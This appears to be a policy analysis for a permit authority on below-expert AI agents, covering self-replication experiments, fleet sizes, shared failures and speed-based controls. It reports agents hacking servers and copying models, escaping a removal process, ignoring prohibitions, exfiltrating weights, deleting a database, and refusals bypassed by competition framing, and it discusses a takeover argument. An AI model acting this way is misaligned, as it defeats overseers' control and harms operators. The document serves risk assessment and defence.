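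However, besides supplying information, the harness divided the attack into stages and checked that the model had completed each one before starting the next. It also forced the model to abandon an approach after repeated failures, which the model tended not to do by itself. Recovering from failure had seemed a good candidate for the step that needs an expert, and in the worm, experts had written part of that step into the software. The experiment therefore shows what a weak model can do inside a harness that skilled people have built for the purpose. Guan and colleagues have not released their harness, but criminals could build one and rent it out, as DarkSide did with its extortion software.

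The agent also rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, although nobody had told it to. This did not help it leave the test network, because the researchers had put the containment controls outside the machines it could take over.

### Copying the whole model

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a lab that studies security risks from AI, mainly tested whether agents could copy a model to another server, which the worm's copies did not have to do in its main runs. They told each agent to break into a server through a flawed web application and install a model there, along with the harness and the software needed to run them. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

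| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 25 (81%) | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 9 (36%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
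| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 34 (94%) | 12 (33%) |

The most important result for below-expert agents comes from Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It runs on one GPU that rents for a dollar or two an hour. It produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 59 runs, or 27 percent. Excluding the runs it refused, it succeeded in a third.

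Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 81 percent, but it installed a Qwen model rather than copying itself. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models secret, so the agent had no access to them. The result therefore measures how well a strong agent can set up a weaker one on a machine it has taken over.

At least on these simple targets, breaking in was easier than getting a copy to run. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server every time but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6 improved on it mostly in moving the weights and getting the model to run, which is ordinary technical work that developers want agents to do well. Small models may be improving too. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a copy, while its successor of the same size did so in four of 31 runs, though that is too few runs to be sure the successor is better.

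Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could continue the attack. They placed four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each target with a different flaw, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, installed itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not that it would usually work. If each hop had a 33 percent chance of success, a chain of three would succeed about one time in 27.

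### How fast the copies could multiply

Palisade has also published a simulator that projects how such copies would multiply. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator projects 13,000 copies in twelve hours for Opus. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines.

A simple formula gives the same number. Suppose every copy attacks one new machine in each round and succeeds with probability *p*. After *n* rounds, one original becomes (1 + *p*)ⁿ copies on average. At 45 minutes a round, there are 16 rounds in twelve hours, so an 81 percent success rate gives 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,000 copies. The table below shows the results for different round times, success rates and supplies of machines.

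| Time per round | 81% of attacks succeed | 33% succeed | 81% succeed, but only one search in ten finds a suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.5 million | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| 45 minutes | 13,000 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 60 minutes | 1,200 | 32 | 2.5 |

Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy, and the projection varies more than a thousandfold across that range. The supply of machines matters even more. If nine searches in ten find nothing suitable, the projection falls from 13,000 copies to three or four. An agent that can reach only 50 suitable machines can make at most 50 copies, however fast it works.

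The projection also seems to give every copy the success rate of Opus 4.6, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19 percent of the time. If one Opus agent keeps installing Qwen copies and those copies spread at Qwen's rate, there are about 66 copies after twelve hours. To reach 13,000, an attacker would first have to steal Opus's weights or find an open-weight model that succeeds as often.

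The table gives some support for limiting capability. While vulnerable machines are plentiful, an agent that succeeds a third of the time produces far fewer copies than one that succeeds four times in five, because the difference compounds. A limit would slow the spread, giving defenders time, but would not prevent it. If suitable machines are scarce, both agents could end up on all of them, though the weaker one would take longer.

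Air and colleagues think that finding servers with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle to spreading outside a laboratory. That obstacle may shrink, because cheap TV boxes can also run capable models. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports experiments showing this by Anthropic's red team, which tests AI for dangerous uses. The team warned that small models may soon be able to spread across such devices, though the article does not report any model that has done so. Judging by the size of the Mirai botnet, the supply of devices could become very large.

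### Copying without an instruction to copy

In both experiments, people told the agents to spread. That is enough to assess misuse, since a criminal would give the same instruction. But the applicant wants its agents to chase invoices, so the authority also needs to know whether an agent might copy itself during ordinary work.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models, ten times each in two situations. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster, a group of machines that share work, and had permission to start more copies of the service. In one test, requests piled up and the agent had to bring its response times back to normal. Nobody mentioned copying, but it was the obvious solution. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in all ten trials, but only the Qwen agent made more than it needed, which it did every time.

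Zhang and colleagues then told some of the agents not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in two of ten trials, down from nine. But Qwen3-32B still copied itself in nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten, so a written prohibition is not a reliable limit. When the instructions added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a worrying tendency to ignore limits when an agent's survival is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

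In the other test, which more closely resembled a threat of termination, the agent had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. The only lasting solution was to set up a separate service that the process did not affect, which the researchers counted as an escape. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials and DeepSeek-V3 in five. In Liu and colleagues' results for all 21 models, none with 32 billion parameters or fewer escaped more than once in ten trials. Some small models still made too many copies. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, did so in seven trials but never escaped.

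The agents were told to keep the service running, and engineers normally do that by starting more copies, so these results are not evidence of a drive to survive. The agents also used only permissions they already had. There is little evidence of models copying themselves when their task doesn't call for it. According to Air and colleagues, UK AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents about a plan to make it comply with harmful requests, but that was a large model in a situation designed to provoke the behavior.

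The more likely problem with an office agent is therefore that it may start too many copies of itself when it is told to clear a backlog and allowed to start more. The applicant can prevent this by withholding that permission or by setting a maximum number of copies in software that the agent cannot change.

### How much real networks would differ

Critics of the Palisade experiment have focused on its artificial targets. A security expert in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* points out that the researchers planted the targets' weaknesses, and that malware has copied itself for decades. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, calls the steps fairly standard intrusion work and worries more about criminals using agents than about agents acting alone.

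The individual weaknesses are realistic. Guan and colleagues took theirs from public lists of flaws and bad practices that attackers exploit, and the attacker in the AWS case relied on similar ones. But the experiments had unrealistically many of them. A real network mixes a few vulnerable machines with many sound ones, and neither experiment tested how well an agent finds the vulnerable ones. Air and colleagues even gave the agent each target's address. They also stored login details for the whole server where a successful intruder would find them, which they acknowledge is rare in practice.

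A more serious limitation is that neither experiment used software that detects and blocks intruders, and in Guan's network every machine could reach every other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the worm is stronger evidence that an agent can adapt than that it can avoid detection. It adds that dividing up a network, isolating infected machines, canceling stolen logins and installing fixes would still block the worm's paths.

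Air and colleagues reply that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, while an agent makes a copy in an hour or less. The comparison is a little unfair, because human intruders usually try to hide and these agents did not. Guan's worm left regular traces that a monitoring system could look for, and it needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out concealment, so their results don't show how well a worm could hide if its makers designed it to.

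The size of the files also makes copying easier to notice. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. At 100 megabits per second it takes more than two and a half hours, almost as long as Palisade's whole chain took. Watkins argues that the strongest models need too many resources to spread this way at all. That is a good reason to worry less about the largest models, but a weaker reason to worry less about small ones. Companies that work with AI routinely move files this large, some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead, and in Guan's design most infected machines never receive the weights.

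### What this means for the first premise

Nobody has rated either small model against the Future of Life Institute's tiers, but both are well behind the frontier and would probably count as below expert level. With a suitable harness, such a model can spread through poorly protected machines without anyone directing it. The first premise is therefore false if it means that only an expert-level model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack. The experiments do not show that such a model could get through a well-defended network, stay hidden, or spread across the open internet.

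These tests are also weak evidence about whether such a worm could cause a catastrophe. In 2017 the WannaCry worm, whose attacks were fixed in advance, disabled hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, although a fix for the flaw it used had been available for months. Guan's worm is far slower, but fixing one flaw would not stop it, so it might keep spreading for longer. That makes large harm more plausible, but to cause a catastrophe the worm would still have to reach systems such as power or payments, and operators would have to fail to isolate them.

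Denying the applicant a permit would do little to prevent such a worm, because anyone can already download the model and a criminal would replace the applicant's harness with one made for attacks. The models' refusals would not help much either. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first server, but Air and colleagues could often get around refusals by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

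The results matter more for how the authority tests the agent. A model that fails at hacking in a plain harness may succeed in one built for hacking, so the authority should test it in both the applicant's harness and the strongest one available. It should also check what an intruder would gain by taking over the applicant's servers, which hold GPUs, a working model and the logins of many small firms.

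## Counting copies and what they add

A worm can copy itself only onto the vulnerable machines it finds. A company that runs its agents openly can rent machines instead, so the number of copies it can run depends on its money and the supply of AI chips. That number matters to the applicant's permit because many copies together might make up for the skill each agent lacks. Whether they do depends on the task and on how often copies of the same model make the same mistake.

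### How many copies can run

The number of copies that can run is roughly the available computing power divided by the computing power one copy needs. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and do roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the applicant's model has 27 billion weights, like the smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's experiment, and reads and writes a total of 10,000 tokens per action, a copy taking 500 actions a day needs about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a day.

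Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models. Together they could do about 10²⁵ operations a day, enough for 37 million copies of the applicant's agent. The applicant's 20,000 copies would need about 260 of these chips. At two dollars an hour per chip, they would cost about $12,500 a day, or 62 cents per copy.

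The Future of Life Institute's proposed cap on computing power in use, 10²⁰ operations a second, would not restrain the applicant either. Aguirre supports such caps partly to keep AI from working too quickly, but this one would let the applicant run about 32 million copies, even if the authority counted them all as one system.

Estimating how much human labor the copies represent is harder. Epoch AI attempted this for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, which by its estimate produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a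 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The interval is so wide that the estimate supports little more than "probably millions", and it covers only tasks the model could already do.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total computing power in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from the 1.1 million assumed in the earlier estimate. That change alone would raise the median to about 11 million workers. Chips have also become better suited to running agents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power, measured in operations, grew only 2.6-fold, so counting operations understates the growth in copies.

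*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the whole industry could run at once. It multiplies the number of chips that could be made from the memory shipped between 2025 and 2027 by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model.

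A limit on capability could increase the number of agents, because weaker models usually need less computing power. Falling prices have the same effect. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continued, the budget for the applicant's 20,000 copies today would pay for 260,000 a year from now. A permit should therefore state a maximum number of copies.

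None of these figures shows that a copy can do an employee's job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A below-expert agent would presumably fall further short.

### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) argues that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the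 world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, until they numbered in the billions. Karnofsky argues that if they coordinated against people, they could find or build places to run where nobody could shut them down, recruit human allies and develop weapons. He leaves aside why they might turn against people.

Karnofsky's "human level" covers more than any single person can do. His system can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely, and its copies might match scientists, software engineers and financial traders. Under the Institute's definitions, such a system would be expert-level across a broad range of tasks, so the argument doesn't apply directly to the agents that Tier 2 would permit.

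Parts of the argument still hold for below-expert agents. They can multiply as long as each copy earns more than it costs, which the applicant expects at 62 cents a day. Small models can also spread through poorly protected machines, which might partly protect them from a shutdown. But the argument as a whole works for below-expert agents only if numbers can replace expertise, because developing weapons, making computers more efficient and deceiving a company about what its own servers are doing all seem to require experts. A hundred million clerks could do an enormous amount of clerical work, but it doesn't follow that they could do any of these things.

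### Many attempts at one task

Extra copies help most when one success is enough. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and an over 99 percent chance in 5,000. The applicant's copies together take 5,000 actions about every 43 seconds.

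That formula is too optimistic for copies of one model. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed this by giving models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. The table compares the paper's results with what the formula predicts if every problem in a test is equally hard.

| Model and test | Solved in one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if problems are equally hard | Solved at least once |
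|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite (repairs to real software) | 15.9% | 250 | Over 99.9% | 56% |
| Pythia-160M on MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 57% |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 10,000 | About 86% | 7.1% |

The predictions fail because a success rate of 15.9 percent is an average. A model solves some problems often and others almost never. On CodeContests, none of the Pythia models solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. Another copy has the same weights, so it can only produce what the model could already produce, whereas another person might know the answer.

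The gains were still large. The best system of the time solved 43 percent of the SWE-bench problems in one attempt, and a much weaker model did far better than that with 250 attempts. In just five attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of the problems, more than the 26.7 percent that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved in one, at about a fifth of the cost. These models are old, but an authority that gives a new agent only one try at each task may still rate it below expert level when a thousand copies would together perform above that level.

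To benefit from repeated attempts, someone also has to recognize which ones succeeded. Software tests did this for SWE-bench, though imperfectly, since the tests for 11.3 percent of the problems gave inconsistent results. The mathematics problems had no such check. When Llama-3-8B made 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the share of MATH problems it solved at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when Brown and colleagues tried to select the right answers, either by taking the most common one or by having another model score them, the best method improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent over the same increase in attempts.

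Running many copies of an agent can make up for limited expertise for some harms but not others, partly because some attempts are easier to check. An attacker can tell whether a password opens an account, and a fraudster knows when the money has arrived. Someone with a thousand machine-written plans for producing a virus has no comparable test. Trying even one plan can take weeks of laboratory work, and a failure may not reveal which step went wrong.

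### Long chains of steps

If each step of a long task succeeds independently with probability *r*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *r*ⁿ. An agent with a 97 percent chance of success at each step completes a 20-step task about 54 percent of the time, but a 100-step task only about 5 percent of the time. Running many agents can partly make up for this if someone can recognize a finished job and failed attempts have only minor consequences. With 60 independent agents, the chance that at least one completes the 100 steps is about 95 percent.

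Researchers disagree about how well this simple model describes real agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that success does fall geometrically with the number of steps, and that the risk of failure at each step rises as a run goes on. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that long runs fail mainly because the agent doesn't notice its first error and so cannot undo it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the published evidence, finds moderate support for the idea that errors make later errors more likely, but notes that part of the effect may come from hard tasks, which produce more errors throughout.

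At a fixed average error rate, long tasks are less likely to fail when errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1 percent of its steps. If the errors are independent, about 37 percent of 100-step runs contain none. If the same number of errors all fall in one run out of ten, 90 percent of runs contain none, and each of the others has about ten. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) finds that errors cluster but concludes the opposite, that clustering makes long tasks much more likely to fail. Long runs do become less reliable when one error causes others, because that raises the average error rate.

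An agent whose errors cluster can have a good record between disasters. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. A few short trials could easily miss these failures.

*The Horizon Gap* also points out that agents can lose their safety rules during a long run. A harness often shortens the record of earlier steps to save space, keeping what seems relevant to the task, so it may drop a rule that hasn't come up yet. The applicant could tell its agents never to pay a new supplier without approval and find weeks later that some no longer have the instruction, whereas a limit in the payment software would still be there.

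### Voting, and a million steps without an error

Copies can also check one another by voting. If 101 voters are each right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. This is an instance of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Voting makes a model less reliable on questions it usually gets wrong. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time.

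Shared weights weaken the effect because copies tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose 30 percent of questions mislead nine copies in ten, and each copy is right 60 percent of the time overall. A majority vote among many copies then gets nearly all of these questions wrong and nearly all the others right. The vote is right about 70 percent of the time, and adding more copies does not help.

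When the traps are rare, voting can be very effective. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent ran GPT-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, and chose a single move. For each move, several agents answered independently until one answer led every other by three votes. The software discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

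The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. If a model is right with probability *p* and its errors are independent, requiring a lead of *k* votes reduces the error rate at each step to about ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ. A model that errs once in a thousand moves has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With a required lead of three votes, it errs about once in a billion moves and completes the puzzle 99.9 percent of the time.

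This is strong evidence that a weak model can carry out a very long plan, but people supplied the plan. Meyerson and colleagues gave every agent the strategy for the puzzle, which has only one correct move at each point, and told it the position of the disks. Much of the skill was in dividing up the task, just as much of the skill behind Guan and colleagues' worm was in the harness they built for it. Few harmful plans divide so neatly, though skilled people might divide some and publish the result. How well agents can divide work among themselves is a separate question.

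The experiment also measured how often copies make the same mistake. In a preliminary test, the model went through 10,000 moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. That rules out heavy overlap, but the test could easily have missed a modest one, because independent errors would produce an average of only about 0.01 double errors in a sample that small. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the software accepted long or badly formatted answers, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding such answers reduced the overlap. A few thousand test cases can therefore be enough to measure how often an agent fails, but too few to reveal the failures its copies share.

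### When the copies fail together

Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when many parts fail together because they share a flaw or an input. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima disabled all but one of the nuclear plant's emergency generators. Even a small fraction of failures with a shared cause can make a backup much less effective. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

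At one serious error per million actions, the applicant's agents make ten a day. If the errors are independent, about 97 percent of days will have between 4 and 17. A small support team could handle these errors, and the applicant could insure against the losses.

But the same average could come from a fleet that works perfectly for years and then fails all at once. If a shared flaw made all 20,000 copies commit one serious error each on the same day, once every 2,000 days on average, the long-run rate would still be ten a day. A year-long trial would have an 83 percent chance of recording no errors, and an authority could conclude from that record that the agent was safer than one that made ten errors a day.

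The real pattern would probably fall between these extremes. Copies serve different customers and see different documents, and their output is usually partly random. No one seems to have measured how many of an office agent's errors come from shared causes. Possible shared causes include a bad update to the harness, similar to CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, or a new invoice format that the model misreads every time.

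An attacker could also create a common cause on purpose. Because the applicant's model is open-weight, the attacker can test misleading emails on a private copy and see immediately which ones work, while the applicant sees none of the failed attempts. If one such email in a thousand makes the model send a payment, an attacker who tries 5,000 different ones will very probably find one that works. The attacker then sends that email to all 20,000 copies. It may not work on every copy, because the applicant's harness adds its own instructions and checks, but it could work on many because they share the same weights.

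Having a second copy approve each payment would add little protection, since it might be fooled by the same email. A model from another developer should share fewer flaws, though it may share some if it was trained on similar text. Trying each update on a few hundred copies first would guard against a faulty one, but not against an email that reaches every copy. The authority can test for shared failures by giving many copies the same unusual or misleading documents and recording how many fail on each document, as well as the average failure rate.

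The bank can also limit the loss without knowing how likely a shared failure is. If each copy can spend $50,000, the 20,000 copies together can lose $1 billion, the property-damage threshold for catastrophic harm in the Institute's draft bill. Independent errors of that size would cost about $180 million in a year, while a shared error could cost the full $1 billion at once. If the bank limited each copy to $5,000 a day, the fleet could lose at most $100 million a day, and the total loss would depend on how soon someone noticed.

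## Measuring speed against the time needed to intervene

The cost of a shared error depends on how many actions the agents take before someone halts them. That number is the rate of action multiplied by the reaction time:

actions before the halt = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

The applicant's 10 million actions a day average about 116 a second. If its staff need 20 minutes to notice a fault and another 10 to stop the agents, the agents will take about 208,000 actions in that time. A fault in one copy matters much less, because each of the 20,000 copies acts only about once every three minutes.

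| Reaction time | Actions by one copy | Actions by the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Usually none | 1,200 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 35,000 |
| 30 minutes | 10 | 208,000 |
| 8 hours, if nobody is on duty overnight | 170 | 3.3 million |

Most of those actions may be harmless even during a fault. But if one in a hundred is a wrong payment of $500, the fault costs about $1 million in half an hour and $17 million overnight.

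The formula doesn't depend on how skilled the agents are. Two failures on American stock markets show how much damage programs far simpler than a language model can do through speed alone.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main American stock indexes fell 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of their summary.

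At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. When the company had made an equally large sale before, using both manual orders and programs that accounted for price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

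The 9 percent rule limited how fast the program could sell, but the limit rose with other traders' activity. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. Volume rose, so the program sold faster, although few other buyers were left. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini's price fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

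At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange would not complete any trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

There was a second crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms' own systems automatically paused trading, and some firms then stopped buying because they couldn't tell whether the prices were real. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments before. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and after the market closed the exchanges agreed to cancel the trades made at those extreme prices.

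The sell program was one of several causes. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and in 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with adding to the selling pressure by placing large orders he meant to cancel.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its failure on August 1, 2012 began with an installation mistake, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail.

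Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July its technicians put new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched that code on. The old code was originally able to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. The eighth server therefore kept trading after customers' orders were complete.

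The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. The trades left Knight with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, on which it lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when trading began, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the router rather than detecting the problem. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept running, and one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to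 them. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its positions grew by an average of more than $2 million every second that day, so an automatic cutoff at the limit could have ended the episode almost immediately.

A cutoff also works before anyone understands the fault. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC adviser says a dedicated team needed three months just to assemble the share-market data for the 2010 investigation. The pause in E-Mini trading had lasted five seconds. A permit could require the applicant's staff to halt the agents first and look for the cause later.

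### Circuit breakers, rate limits and delays

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends learning from financial regulation about multi-agent systems. Three tools from financial regulation carry over fairly directly.

A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when some measurement crosses a threshold, so the reaction time no longer depends on people. The applicant could set its payment software to stop all payments if the fleet makes three times its normal number in a minute. If stopping them took ten seconds, the agents would complete about 1,200 actions first, rather than 208,000.

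The main drawback of automatic halts is false alarms. The rise in activity at the end of the month, when many invoices fall due, could be mistaken for a fault, and halting the whole fleet for an hour would delay more than 400,000 actions. But a threshold set too high can miss a real emergency. The American stock market already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, and the flash crash did not trigger them. The SEC then approved a program that paused trading for five minutes in any included stock whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Berman reports wide support for replacing these pauses with price bands, which block only trades outside a set range. The equivalent for office agents would be to block unusually large payments and let other work continue.

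Uncoordinated halts can also do harm. Berman compares the trading firms' separate pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so many people can't see. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, testified that E-Mini prices stopped falling at the pause while share prices, with no such pause, kept dropping. CME had an interest in praising its own mechanism, but the regulators also concluded that the pause had worked. If the applicant's breaker stopped payments but not email, its agents might keep telling suppliers that their money was on its way.

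A rate limit caps how many actions the agents can take in a given time. Halving the rate halves the number of actions before a halt, but it also halves the work done. Limiting only the dangerous actions, such as payments to new suppliers, slows the work less. The 2010 sell program suggests that the cap should be a fixed number, since a cap that rises with incoming work gives the least protection when activity is out of control. However, a fixed cap causes a backlog at busy times.

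Neither tool helps when a single action does all the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) gives the founder's explanation that the hosting company's software let one command erase everything without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to Techyes' *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* (2026). Nobody could have stepped in that quickly, but the deletion would have done much less harm if the hosting company had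 kept the data for a day before erasing it.

Delaying an agent's actions works well if the delay is longer than the time people need to intervene. If a bank holds every payment for an hour and its staff need 30 minutes to notice and stop a fault, they can cancel all the wrong payments before any money moves. The delay is useless if nobody looks for faults during it.

The burden of delays depends on how many actions need them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that share, the applicant's agents would take 80,000 irreversible actions a day. About 28 people could approve them all at ten seconds each, whereas approving every action would take 3,500 people. But the share is probably much higher for an office agent. Anthropic counts an email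 to a customer as irreversible, and nearly half of the actions it examined were in software engineering, where most changes are easy to undo. The 0.8 percent figure also relies on Claude's own classifications. At 10 percent, the applicant would need about 350 people, so it would be better to hold routine messages for a few minutes and require approval only for large or unusual payments.

People often stop approving each step as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, which suggests that they were still watching. One person can supervise one agent this way, but the applicant's staff could not supervise 20,000 copies.

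### A speed limit in the hardware

Aguirre proposes building controls into AI chips. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, could limit how fast a model runs. It could also license a small amount of computation at a time, so that the model stops if the governor doesn't renew the license.

The license would do more than the speed limit to control the applicant's agents. If each license let the agents run for ten minutes, the fleet could take at most about 69,000 more actions after the governor decided to stop it, even if the applicant's own controls had failed. A speed limit on each model would change little unless it were very low, because the fleet's speed comes from the number of copies. It would also slow harmless work, such as reading a long contract.

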